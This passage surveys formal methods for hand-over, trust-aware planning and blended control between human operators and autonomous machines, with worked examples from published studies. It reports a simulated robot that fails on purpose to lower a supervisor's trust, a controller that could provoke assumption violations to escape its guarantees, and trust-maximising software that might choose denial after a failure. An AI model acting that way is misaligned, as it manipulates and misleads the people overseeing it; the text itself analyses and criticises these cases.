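The larger example is a two-lane road of ten squares, with odd numbers in one lane and even numbers in the other. The automated car, A, starts on square 4 and has to follow car B, directly ahead on square 6. Car C starts in the other lane, slightly behind A, on square 1. In each step, A and C can advance by up to two squares and B by one. To follow B, A must always be able to see it, and A sees two squares ahead unless another car blocks the view. The cars must not collide, and two cars side by side may not cross each other's paths.

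No controller can guarantee all this. If B reaches 8 and C reaches 5 while A is on 4 or 6, C can block both A's view and its path in the next step. For T = 1, the algorithm produces three assumptions, all about the first move. Car A requests a takeover if

- B moves to 8 and C moves to 5,
- B stays on 6 and C moves to 3, or
- B stays on 6 and C moves to 5.

The first of these leads straight to the position from which C can force the failure. In the other two, B has not moved yet, so the environment needs at least one more move to reach that position. These two are probably on the list because the algorithm prefers early cuts. Cutting this early means that the system asks the driver to take over merely because a car in the next lane has drawn level.

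The response time T cannot exceed 1 in this example because the critical position is a single step from the start. With T = 2, the algorithm would remove a region that includes the starting position, and the theorem would no longer apply. Even with T = 1, the driver does not have a full step between the move that triggers the request and the critical position.

### Turning seconds into steps

The theorem counts T from the state before the move that breaks the assumption. That move uses up one step, so when the car observes it, only T − 1 steps remain. If the operator needs t seconds and each step of the model lasts Δ seconds, a cautious choice is therefore

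T = ⌈t / Δ⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

| Time the operator needs | T with 1-second steps | T with half-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 4 | 6 |
| 7 s | 8 | 15 |
| 10.3 s | 12 | 22 |

Li and colleagues mention reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, from a 1982 source on drivers' reactions to events on the road. Those figures suit someone who is already driving. The other two rows give the planned times for which 8 per cent and 1 per cent of the older drivers in the reading experiment would be too slow.

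Measured takeover times also end at the driver's first input, but the driver must then stabilise the vehicle, as *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) points out. If stabilising it takes two more seconds, a 7-second takeover needs T = 10 with 1-second steps.

A larger T makes the model bigger because the map has to reach as far as the cars can travel in T steps. Three cars have at most 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible arrangements on ten squares and 59,280 on 40 squares. Six cars on 40 squares have about 2.8 billion. The counterstrategy may visit only some of these, but the algorithm stores every node it does visit, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation of their method.

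A large T also makes most requests unnecessary. Suppose that at every step the environment makes a harmful or a harmless move with equal probability, and that a single harmless move removes the danger. With T = 8, a failure requires seven more harmful moves after the one that triggers the request, so only one request in 128 would have been followed by a failure if the machine had kept control. Drivers who receive so many needless requests may start to ignore them.

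Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, gives a numerical example of a similar problem. A self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s passes a slow queue in the next lane, and any car in the queue might pull out. The self-driving car needs 40 m to stop, for which Seshia allows 2 seconds. The cars are 2 m wide and centred in 3 m lanes, which leaves a 1 m gap between cars in adjacent lanes. Seshia concludes that the self-driving car is safe as long as the nearest car in the queue drifts sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s, and that its sensors can check both conditions continuously.

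However, 2 seconds is the time the car takes to cover 40 m at full speed. If it brakes evenly to a stop over that distance, it takes 4 seconds, which is long enough for the second car to close the gap at 0.25 m/s. The synthesis can't correct an assumption based on a wrong stopping time, so the monitor could accept a drift that ends in a collision.

### After the request

The theorem covers the time until the request and the T − 1 steps after it, but not what the operator does next. The environment can force a failure from every node of the counterstrategy graph, including the start. Li and colleagues give the operator the same inputs and outputs as the machine, so within the model the operator plays the same game and can lose in the same way.

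A real operator can succeed by knowing or doing something that the model leaves out. The driver of car A might notice the driver of car C waving them through, or might sound the horn. The driver can also give up the goal of keeping B in sight, which the machine's specification doesn't allow. Losing B isn't dangerous in itself if the driver knows the way. Otherwise the operator depends on a harmless environment. This is often a reasonable assumption, since few drivers are trying to separate two other cars, but it rests on how people drive and not on the proof.

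The controller's behaviour while it waits for the operator also needs attention. Bloem and colleagues note that a controller synthesised to meet its guarantees under certain assumptions may do anything once an assumption fails. Their example is a flight control system designed for a limited number of planes, which might stop serving all of them when one more arrives. In the 2014 method, a broken assumption also triggers the request to the operator, so the controller no longer has to meet its guarantees during the time the operator needs to respond. The distances in the graph show that the machine still has legal moves in those T − 1 steps, but the synthesis doesn't make it choose them. The designer has to add that requirement, for instance by keeping the rules against collisions in force during the wait.

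A controller might even cause the violation itself. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures a player. A car could likewise move into a position where the other cars can't avoid breaking an assumption, hand over to the driver, and still count as correct. Conner and colleagues test for this weakness with *well-separation*, which checks whether the machine can force the environment to violate its assumptions. The example with x and y fails the test in the simplest way, because no environment can satisfy its assumptions.

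Conner and colleagues also found that some realizable specifications for robots produced controllers that entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their software therefore checks each synthesised controller for these cycles before a robot runs it. A designer of hand-over protocols could do the same, and look for states in which the machine causes a request it could have avoided.

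The 2014 method has no fallback state either, and it assumes that the operator takes over during or after the T − 1 steps. Seshia proposes switching to a degraded mode with a weaker specification when an assumption fails. Car A, for example, could drop the requirement to follow B and keep only the rule against collisions. A second synthesis run can check in advance whether the weaker specification is realizable from every state in which a request can occur. If it is, the car is safe in the model even when the driver is asleep.

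A protocol can also tell the operator what to avoid. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (2015) considers games that the machine cannot win alone, and computes guidelines for the person that keep the system safe while restricting them as little as possible. It leaves open how to present the guidelines, which matters a great deal when a driver has only a few seconds to act.

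### Switching authority when the response is uncertain

The 2014 method's guarantee covers only operators who are in control after T steps. Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu replaced this condition with a probabilistic model in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*. Their controller can request attention before it needs help, but the operator's attention rises only with some probability, and authority can pass to the operator only in an attentive state.

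Their first example is a robot arm that has to put one small and one large object into a box. Working alone, the arm succeeds with the small object in 85 per cent of attempts and with the large one in 50 per cent. With the operator steering it remotely, the figures are 95 and 75 per cent. Each step costs 10 units of effort if the operator ends it attentive and 5 if not. To combine the models, Fu and Topcu multiply probabilities. If the operator becomes attentive with probability 0.75 and the arm succeeds with probability 0.85, both happen with probability 0.64. (The paper prints 0.7225, which is 0.85 × 0.85.)

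The best strategy depends on how the designer weighs speed against the operator's effort. If only speed matters, the arm always requests attention, and the operator takes over both objects whenever possible. If only effort matters, the arm never requests attention and does everything itself. With a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on effort, the arm requests attention while the large object is on the table and stops once only the small one is left. An operator who is already attentive then makes one attempt at the small object while the arm signals that they can relax. If their attention drops, the arm makes any further attempts itself.

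This division makes sense because, on average, the operator saves two thirds of an attempt on the large object (1.33 attempts instead of 2) but only about an eighth of one on the small object (1.05 instead of 1.18). A protocol based only on whether the machine might fail would not account for this difference.

The algorithm maximises a *discounted* probability of success, in which later successes count for less, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. With the discount factor of 0.98 per step in this example, certain success after 50 steps scores about 0.36, the same as a 36 per cent chance of immediate success. Discounting is reasonable for clearing a table, but a designer who cares mainly about safety would also want the undiscounted probability.

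In the second example, a robot crosses a grid with four types of ground and should reach certain regions "while avoiding all the obstacles". The printed specification expresses the last part as "always eventually not unsafe", which allows the robot to hit obstacles any number of times, as long as it keeps getting clear of them. "Always not unsafe" would match the text. The printed formula may only be a misprint, but a synthesis tool would follow it.

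Fu and Topcu acknowledge that they take all the models as given, although in practice someone has to learn them from experiments. They also acknowledge that the operator's skill in their model doesn't depend on mental state, so a bored or tired operator steers as well as a fresh one. In a Level 3 car, this would leave out one of the main reasons a hand-over can go wrong.

### Keeping a Level 3 driver ready

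A protocol can also try to keep T small by ensuring the driver is attentive before any request. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) does this for cars under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which covered speeds up to 60 km/h when it was adopted in 2020. The regulation also fills the gap left by the 2014 method. If the driver doesn't respond to a request, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which can mean stopping in a motorway lane. The driver's attention then mainly affects how often the car has to stop.

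The controller classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. When attention drops, it can switch two alerts on or off and choose between two speeds. The driver is not fully attentive in 16 situations (two levels of attention, four combinations of alerts and two speeds). The controller has eight possible responses in each, which gives 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. A genetic algorithm searches among them, and a probabilistic model checker computes each candidate's expected nuisance to the driver, journey progress and risk. These values are reliable for the model, but the search may miss a better controller.

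The inputs are harder to obtain. A neural network uses eye movements, heart rate, sweating and vehicle data to predict whether, how soon and how well the driver would respond to a request, with accuracies of 96, 93 and 83 per cent respectively. Calinescu and colleagues consider this good enough because the car can always stop instead. The model also needs the rates at which drivers lose and regain attention under each combination of alerts and speed, which Calinescu and colleagues describe as much harder to determine than the controller's own timing. They present the whole approach as work in progress.

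### Requests to a person with their own task

So far, the operator's only purpose has been to help the machine. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot and a person who share a workspace and take turns, each with a task that the other doesn't know. The person is now the environment in the game. The robot doesn't hand over control, but it can request a particular action when the person's behaviour blocks its task.

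Gitelson and colleagues compute *strategy templates*, which describe infinitely many strategies through three kinds of rule, whereas a conventional synthesis tool returns one fixed strategy. The player must never take an *unsafe* action and may take a *co-live* action only a finite number of times. A *live group* is a set of actions from which the player must choose infinitely often if the game returns infinitely often to the states where they are available. The algorithm produces one template for the robot and one for the person, and the robot completes its task if both follow their templates.

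At run time the robot picks at random among the actions that its template allows. If the person gets in the way, the game eventually returns to a similar state and the robot may try a different action. The robot always warns the person about unsafe actions. For the other two kinds of rule, it counts how often the person breaks them and gives feedback only when the frequency exceeds a threshold, α. Counting is one way to handle the monitoring problem in the example with x and y, because a monitor can count how often x has been false even though it can never detect that "always eventually x" has failed.

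In a test, a real robot arm and a person placed blocks on a grid of nine cells. The robot had to keep returning to arrangements with at least four filled cells, no two of them adjacent, while the person wanted to fill a diagonal. A diagonal plus one more corner satisfies both goals, but a robot committed to a different pattern could get stuck for ever. The model had about 7,000 states, and computing the templates took about 6 seconds.

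A larger test used the cooking game Overcooked, which had about 68,000 states and took 3 minutes of computation. When the robot and a simulated person had the same recipe, the robot never needed to give feedback. When no soup could satisfy both recipes, the two took turns, and with α at 0.07 each got its own recipe about half the time. When the recipes differed but some soups satisfied both, more frequent feedback raised the share of runs that satisfied both to as much as 95 per cent.

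The guarantee holds only if the person eventually heeds the feedback, and in the cooking game a program played the person. The theorem also requires that the person take a co-live action only finitely often, but someone who takes one in 5 per cent of their moves forever stays below a threshold of 0.07 and never receives any feedback, so the robot might never complete its task. Setting α to zero fixes this but causes more interruptions. The robot can only warn about unsafe actions, so a person who misses or disagrees with the warning can still cause the failure.

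## Planning around an operator who tires and makes mistakes

Fu and Topcu's model assumes that fatigue doesn't affect how well the operator steers. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) plans a surveillance drone's flights around an operator whose work gets worse with fatigue. The drone flies itself between six waypoints. At each one the operator steers the camera, and if the image is poor, the drone circles for another attempt. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also picks the next road. Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. The journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016), uses the same scenario and two kinds of model, an MDP and a stochastic game.

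### What a tired operator costs

The operator model is a Markov chain that counts camera tasks. For each task, the workload is low or high with equal probability. In the main example, the operator gets a good image with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload. Once the count reaches a threshold T, the model multiplies the probability of a good image under either workload by a fatigue factor f, for example 0.7.

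A fresh operator's average accuracy is therefore 0.85, so a good image takes 1/0.85 = 1.18 passes on average. A tired operator's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, which raises the average to 1/0.595 = 1.68 passes.

That half a pass adds little time to the mission. A pass takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds about 5 units per waypoint, while each leg of the route takes 60. Over three waypoints it adds 15 units, a quarter of a single leg. Fatigue may not set in at all, because a fresh operator needs about 3.5 tasks to get three good images, and the fatigue threshold T is 10 in several of the experiments. In the study's own comparisons, the operator's choice of roads changed the results most, followed by the operator's basic accuracy and then fatigue.

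The effect is also small because the model omits some consequences of mistakes and some causes of fatigue. Its operator always recognises a poor image and requests another pass, so a mistake adds time but never causes a missed target. The counter tracks tasks rather than hours, so someone who has watched an empty road all afternoon still counts as fresh, contrary to the vigilance experiments. Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they invented the parameters, guided by general trends in human-factors research. Their figures therefore demonstrate the method but don't predict how a real crew would perform.

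### Computing a flight plan

The drone model is an MDP with 63 states: 6 waypoints, 9 points along the roads, and 8 angles of approach around each waypoint. The operator model and the drone model share two actions, "loiter" and "fly", and take them together. When the operator requests another pass, for instance, the drone has to loiter. The combined MDP has about 60,000 states, far fewer than the ten billion that the model checker PRISM can handle. For the fastest mission, PRISM looks for the values V that satisfy

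V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ],

where V(s) is the expected time left from state s, c(s, a) is the time that action a takes, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The drone's strategy is to take the action with the smallest value in each state.

The best plan depends on how the operator behaves. In one mission, a drone starts at waypoint 1 and must cover waypoints 2 and 6 using as little fuel as possible, with each leg using one unit. If the operator always avoids restricted zones, the best plan goes to waypoint 6 first, returns through waypoint 1 and continues to waypoint 2, using 8 units. If the operator tends to enter the zones, the drone goes to waypoint 2 first, and the operator then sends it through a zone to waypoint 6, using 5 units. Feng and colleagues suggest that such an operator may lack training or be too busy to recognise the danger. The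 second plan exploits this weakness to save fuel because the specification mentions only fuel.

If the specification covers both time and restricted zones, no single plan is best. The drone can finish in about 400 time units on average with 0.75 expected visits to restricted zones, or avoid the zones altogether if the mission may take 1,040 units. PRISM computes the *Pareto curve* between these extremes, which contains the plans that can't do better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Choosing between the two extreme plans by coin toss would give 720 units and 0.375 visits on average, so the curve must include a plan at least that good. The operator picks a point on the curve, and the software supplies the plan.

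### When the operator's choices have no known probabilities

All these plans require the designer to know how often the operator picks each road. The second version of the study lets the operator pick any road at a checkpoint and any angle at a waypoint, which makes the model a stochastic game. The model still assigns probabilities to camera accuracy. In states where the operator chooses, the equation takes a maximum instead of a minimum, so the plan is based on whichever choice delays the mission most.

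The worst case can be an absurd one, in which the operator sends the drone round waypoints 2, 6 and 5 forever during a mission meant to cover all six waypoints. Feng and colleagues therefore added a *delegation probability*, the chance that the operator leaves the choice at a checkpoint to the drone. This probability doesn't depend on the map, so designers could measure it during training. In the mission with three waypoints, the worst-case average time is about 3,500 units without delegation. With a delegation probability of 0.4 or more, the reported times are all about 500 units or less.

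Such a large improvement depends on the model randomly redrawing, at every checkpoint, whether the operator delegates. With a delegation probability of 0.4, the chance that an operator keeps five decisions in a row is only 0.6⁵, or 8 per cent. A real operator who has just received new orders may keep every decision for the rest of the flight, in which case the relevant figure is 3,500. The slowest road may also be the right choice, since the operator may be responding to something outside the model.

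### Between the MDP and the game

An *admissible operating region* is the set of probability distributions that the operator's choices may follow. The region contains a single distribution in the MDP and all distributions in the game without delegation. With three roads, the full region is a triangle whose corners represent always choosing the first, second or third road. The designer can exclude behaviour they consider unrealistic by using a smaller triangle inside it, and the plan's guarantee then covers every operator whose distribution lies in the smaller triangle.

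A simplified version of waypoint 6 shows the effect. Three roads leave it, and only one leads directly to waypoint 2. Suppose that after any other choice the drone turns round at the next road point and comes back, and the operator chooses again. Each wrong choice adds two legs, or 120 time units. If the operator picks the direct road with probability q, the average number of choices is 1/q.

| Assumption about the operator | Lowest value of q | Average number of choices | Average delay |
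|---|---|---|---|
| MDP: direct road half the time | 0.5 | 2 | 120 |
| Game with delegation probability 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 180 |
| Region: direct road at least 30% of the time | 0.3 | 3.3 | 280 |
| Region: direct road at least 20% of the time | 0.2 | 5 | 480 |
| Game without delegation | 0 | no limit | no limit |

Feng and colleagues propose narrowing the region step by step. The designer finds the corner of the region that limits the mission most, collects data on the operator behaviour it represents, and computes a new plan. If the operator took the direct road in 40 per cent of 265 independent choices, for instance, the designer could use Hoeffding's inequality to set the region to "at least 30 per cent" with 99 per cent confidence. The 2015 study describes these regions as an extension and reports no experiments with them.

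*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) offers a later way to do such calculations when probabilities are known only within bounds. In its example, a robot's fast action reaches the goal with probability 0.78, give or take 0.1, so the worst case is 0.68. If the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.65, only this action is acceptable. Lowering the requirement to 0.6 also admits a slower, two-step route. The method returns as many acceptable actions as possible in each state, rather than a single strategy, and the guarantee holds whichever one the robot takes. The paper isn't about operators, but the same approach could leave an operator several safe roads to choose from. It handles hundreds of thousands of states, more than the drone needs.

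*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends such bounds to games in which both players move at once, as the machine and the operator do in the toy tank. Its method also covers players with different goals, so the operator need not be modelled as an opponent. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) adds players whose motives depend on their beliefs, and applies this to people in traffic. Both methods run in PRISM-games, the extension of PRISM that the drone study used.

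### Trust as a hidden state

The drone's strategy may depend on the operator's current workload, which a real drone can't observe. Later studies therefore use partially observable MDPs, and many treat the operator's trust as the hidden state.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot clear three water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can step in and move it instead. The software estimates the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, and updates the estimate after each success, failure or intervention. In the model, the person leaves the robot alone with probability

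P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = b × r_s + (1 − b) × r_f,

where b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust, and r_s and r_f are the rewards for success and failure. For the glass these are 3 and −9. If b is 0.75, x is zero and the person steps in half the time. If b is 0.9, the person steps in 14 per cent of the time.

The best plan therefore starts with the bottles, where a failure carries no penalty, and leaves the glass until trust has grown. A plan that doesn't account for trust starts with the glass because the glass is worth most. Among 201 online participants, the trust-based plan reduced interventions by 31 per cent for the glass and 54 per cent for the can. With a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 71 and 100 per cent. The robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention was unnecessary, and the results can't show whether people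 would still step in when they should.

The evidence for the trust model itself was thin. The model fitted data from 222 people only slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihood −153.4 against −156.4). The two models score about the same on Akaike's criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

#### Lowering trust on purpose

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try yields an average reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, while an intervention yields 0. They let this robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for each bottle from 1 to 0.3. In the resulting plan, the robot reaches for the can first to see whether the person intervenes. If the person doesn't, their trust is probably too high, and the robot deliberately fails with the bottles before it reaches for the glass.

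Losing three bottles reduces the total reward by 0.9, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if it makes the operator at least 12 percentage points more likely to intervene at the glass. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be at least 38 points. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. Maximising trust is therefore the wrong goal for a machine that often fails.

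Staged failures are a poor way to correct it in most plants, though. The arm in the study couldn't speak, but a machine with a display can warn the operator about the glass. And an operator who finds out that some failures are deliberate has less reason to take the next one seriously.

#### Drivers who take over from a car

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) used the same formula to plan a car's route. In an online study, 100 participants watched driving videos, rated their trust and said whether they would take over. Trust improved the fit much more here, raising the log-likelihood from −446.8 to −359.4. The trust-based route met an oncoming lorry first and a crossing pedestrian last, while the ordinary route met the pedestrian first. In a driving simulator, with 11 people on each route, those on the trust-based route took over less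 often and scored higher on the study's reward.

That reward gives points for successful automated driving and none for manual driving, and the simulated car handled everything safely. As with the robot, the experiment counted every takeover as a loss. For ethical reasons, the videos included no crashes or near-crashes, so the data don't measure how trust falls after one.

The formula also fits one of the results badly. For the oncoming lorry, r_s is 1 and r_f is 0, so x can't exceed 1, and the predicted takeover rate can't fall below 27 per cent even with complete trust. In the simulator, none of the 22 drivers took over for the lorry. At a true rate of 27 per cent, this would happen in about one in 1,000 experiments. The model ranked the three hazards correctly, which may be enough for choosing a pleasant route, but a safety guarantee needs accurate probabilities.

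### Workload that the machine can influence

In the drone model, the operator's workload is random, and nothing can change it. In two later studies, the machine can influence workload, in one by changing how much it displays and in the other by changing how many tasks it passes to the operator.

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) treat trust and workload as hidden and estimate them from whether people follow a recommendation and how quickly they respond. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen while a robot, right 70 per cent of the time, recommended light or heavy armour. A search takes 7 seconds in heavy armour. In light armour it takes 3, plus 20 more if there are gunmen. Following a recommendation of light armour therefore takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, so someone who sees only the recommendation should always wear heavy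 armour. Sensor readings and thermal images can reveal the robot's errors, but they take time to study.

The software decided how much of this to show, using a model based on 196 people. In tests with 100 and 97 other people, always showing everything led to the best decisions but slow responses. The adaptive policies fell between the fullest and the barest display on both measures. One of them led to better but slower decisions than a fixed medium display. Adapting the display let the designer trade accuracy against speed, but did not clearly improve both. Akash and colleagues note that they fitted the model to missions in which the display stayed the same, whereas the controller sometimes changed it rapidly.

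*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) measures how accuracy falls with load, which the drone study did not. Participants had two minutes to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 radar contacts as hostile or not. The rule they followed, applied correctly, detects 87 per cent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 4.6 per cent of the others. The results were close to those of a simple model in which each contact takes 12 seconds and the system guesses any that the operator doesn't reach. With 15 contacts, the system in this model guesses a third of them, so detection falls to about 75 per cent and false alarms rise to 20 per cent. The automatic classifier alone detects 81 per cent of hostile contacts with 18 per cent false alarms, so at that load the operator makes the result worse.

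The software therefore refers only the contacts where the operator's answer should reduce the expected cost most, rarely more than 9 out of 30. In a second experiment, with 14 valid participants, this led to a significantly lower cost than referring 7 contacts at random. However, Kaza and colleagues excluded everyone who completed less than 55 per cent of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. Some may not have been trying, but others may have been the people who coped worst with the load. Participants could also rest between rounds, so the measurements cover workload but not fatigue.

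### Trust and the decision to request help

A supervisor's trust also affects when a machine should request help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a robot that collects objects from shelves. The team scores 3 if the robot succeeds alone, −4 if it fails, 1 if it requests help, and 0 if the supervisor interrupts. Suppose the robot succeeds with probability q and the supervisor lets it try with probability r. Looking only at the next object, it should try if

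r × (3q − 4(1 − q)) > 1.

With a supervisor who never interrupts, q has to exceed 71 per cent. If the supervisor interrupts half the time, the threshold rises to 86 per cent, so lower trust makes requests worthwhile in more cases. The fitted model also suggests that a request in a difficult case can raise trust, which the one-step calculation leaves out. In experiments, a policy that took trust into account outperformed one that didn't. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) reports an improvement over its baseline for most but not all participants when the supervisor also had a target to track on screen.

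*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compared ways for a robot to respond after a failure. A long explanation was best at restoring low trust, but denial was best at preventing a loss of trust. Software that maximised trust might therefore choose denial, depriving the supervisor of the information they need to step in next time. The study presents a behaviour model but leaves the policy for managing trust to future work.

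Questionnaires have a similar weakness as a measure of success, because ratings of trust, comfort or workload don't show whether people notice the machine's errors. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), an agent that adapted its help to physiological data received the lowest workload rating and an average trust rating of 3.54, against 3.20 and 3.04 for two alternatives. Trust in all three fell when participants were overloaded. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), people merge with an automated car 20 times under each of three controllers, then rate their comfort, their trust and how well they could anticipate the car.

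*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses formal synthesis with the supervisor's trust as a hidden variable. Its logic can express requirements on the robot's estimate of that trust, for instance that the estimated probability of low trust always stays below some limit. If the trust model is wrong, the robot can satisfy such a requirement while the supervisor's actual trust is very low.

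## Blending the operator's commands with the machine's

With blending, the operator and the machine act at once, and a weighted rule combines their commands. In the trust studies, only one of them had control at any moment, because the machine acted until a person stepped in. Blending is common in powered wheelchairs, where the user steers and software helps to avoid obstacles. It gives the operator some control throughout, which matters because people usually want to keep as much as possible. As evidence of this preference, Cubuktepe and colleagues cite a study of people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive robot.

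In *linear blending*, the joint strategy in each state s is

J(s, a) = b(s) × H(s, a) + (1 − b(s)) × M(s, a),

where H(s, a) is the probability that the operator chooses action a, M(s, a) is the same for the machine, and b(s) is the operator's weight, between 0 and 1. The weight can differ from state to state. A weight of 1 gives the operator full control and a weight of 0 gives it to the machine, so a complete hand-over is a special case of blending.

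This formula mixes probabilities. Many systems average the commands themselves, for instance two steering angles, and that can be dangerous.

### Two safe commands that add up to a crash

Suppose a vehicle approaches a pillar 2 m wide, with the vehicle's own width included. The operator steers to pass 1.5 m to the left of the pillar's centre, and the machine steers to pass 1.5 m to the right. Both routes are safe. If the operator's command has weight b and the machine's has weight 1 − b, the blended route passes 1.5 − 3b metres to the right of the centre. The vehicle therefore hits the pillar when b is between 1/6 and 5/6, and hits the middle of it when the weights are equal.

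Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes the designer's dilemma in choosing how to weight the operator's and the machine's commands when averaging them. Similar weights cause a crash. If the machine has nearly all the weight, it overrides an operator who has chosen a safe route, and if the operator has nearly all of it, the assistance disappears. Trautman proves that averaging is optimal when the operator and the machine each have only one candidate route, but in general not when either has several. The theorem's wording implies that averaging is never optimal with several routes, but Trautman concedes that it still is when the two preferred routes are close together.

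Trautman's alternative keeps several possible routes for both the operator and the machine and picks the most probable combination. Suppose the machine gives the right-hand route a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand one 0.4, while the operator wants to go left. The method multiplies each route's probability by an agreement factor, exp(−d²/2γ), where d is the distance between the machine's route and the operator's, and γ sets how much disagreement is tolerated. If γ = 1 m² and the right-hand route is 3 m from the operator's, it scores 0.6 × e^(−4.5), or about 0.007. The left-hand route matches the operator's and scores 0.4, so the vehicle goes left. The quality of the choice depends on how accurately the designer estimates the probabilities. Trautman reported no experiments, but according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), other researchers have since applied the framework to wheelchair navigation.

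A simpler remedy is to check for unsafe commands and ignore them, but Trautman (2016) warns in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* that this could also overrule an operator who has heard a lift arriving and knows that the crowd ahead is about to clear.

Mixing probabilities avoids this fault. The vehicle goes left with probability b and right otherwise, so it never goes straight on. The method also works for commands that have no average, such as "up" and "right" on a grid. However, choosing at random at every step can cause another problem. Suppose the vehicle needs two moves in the same direction to clear the pillar, and chooses left or right with equal probability each time. Half the time it makes one move each way and ends up in front of the pillar. The machine can prevent this by taking the vehicle's position into account and continuing left once it has moved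 left. To find such a strategy, an algorithm has to calculate the risk of the joint strategy, because the operator's and the machine's strategies may each be safe alone but unsafe when mixed.

### Changing the operator's behaviour as little as possible

Jansen and colleagues turned blending into a synthesis problem. The designer supplies an MDP of the plant, the operator's strategy H, the weights b, and a limit λ on the probability of reaching a bad state. Under H alone, the probability exceeds λ. The algorithm must find a machine strategy M for which the joint strategy J respects the limit and differs from H as little as possible. The difference, D, is the largest change in the probability of any action in any state.

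Written as an optimisation problem, the task is to minimise D under these conditions, for every state s and action a:

- J(s, a) = b(s) × H(s, a) + (1 − b(s)) × M(s, a).
- J(s, a) differs from H(s, a) by at most D.
- In each state, the probabilities in M add up to 1, and so do those in J.
- The risk p(s) is 1 in a bad state. Elsewhere, p(s) = Σ J(s, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′), where the first sum runs over the actions and the second over the possible next states s′.
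- The risk in the starting state is at most λ.

One passage of the paper swaps the two weights, but its formal definition and results use b for the operator's weight, as here. The first condition implies that blending can't change the probability of any action by more than 1 − b. A designer who gives the operator a weight of 0.9 therefore limits the change in any action's probability to 0.1.

The program is nonlinear because the equation for the risk multiplies two unknowns, J and p. Jansen and colleagues could solve it only for very small examples, so they calculate the risks beforehand through *model repair*. Applying the operator's strategy to the MDP gives a Markov chain. A greedy algorithm changes the chain's transition probabilities step by step, within the range that the available actions allow, until the chain meets the specification. The risks in the repaired chain then replace the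 unknown p(s). This makes every condition linear, so standard software can solve the program quickly.

Any solution of the linear program meets the specification, but it may change the operator's behaviour more than necessary. The repair also doesn't take b into account, so the linear program may have no solution when the operator's weight is high, even if the nonlinear program has one.

### A worked example

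The paper's small example can be solved by hand. A robot makes two decisions in a row, each between a riskier and a more careful action. The riskier action leads one step closer to the bad state with probability 0.6, and the careful one with probability 0.4. If x and y are the probabilities of choosing the riskier action at the first and second decision, the robot reaches the bad state with probability

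risk = (0.4 + 0.2x)(0.4 + 0.2y).

The risk is 0.36 if the robot always takes the riskier action and 0.16 if it never does. An operator who picks at random has x = y = 0.5 and a risk of 0.25, which is above the limit of 0.21.

The smallest correction is the same at both decisions, because D measures only the larger change. The condition becomes 0.4 + 0.2x ≤ √0.21, so x can be at most 0.29. Each probability has to fall by 0.21, from 0.5 to 0.29.

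The machine can do no better than always take the careful action, which gives x = 0.5b. To keep x within 0.29, the operator's weight b can be at most 0.58 if it is the same for both decisions. If the weights may differ, the operator can have full control of the first decision, but the weight at the second then has to fall to 0.2.

The first three columns of the table show how the machine's strategy depends on b. The last two go beyond the paper's results. They assume that the robot carries out the operator's command with probability b and otherwise takes an action independently drawn from the machine's strategy.

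| Operator's weight b | Machine takes the riskier action | Joint strategy takes it | Robot does something other than the operator commanded | Risk if the operator always commands the riskier action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0% | 29% | 21% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 29% | 25% | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% | 45% | 0.22 |
| 0 | 29% | 29% | 50% | 0.21 |

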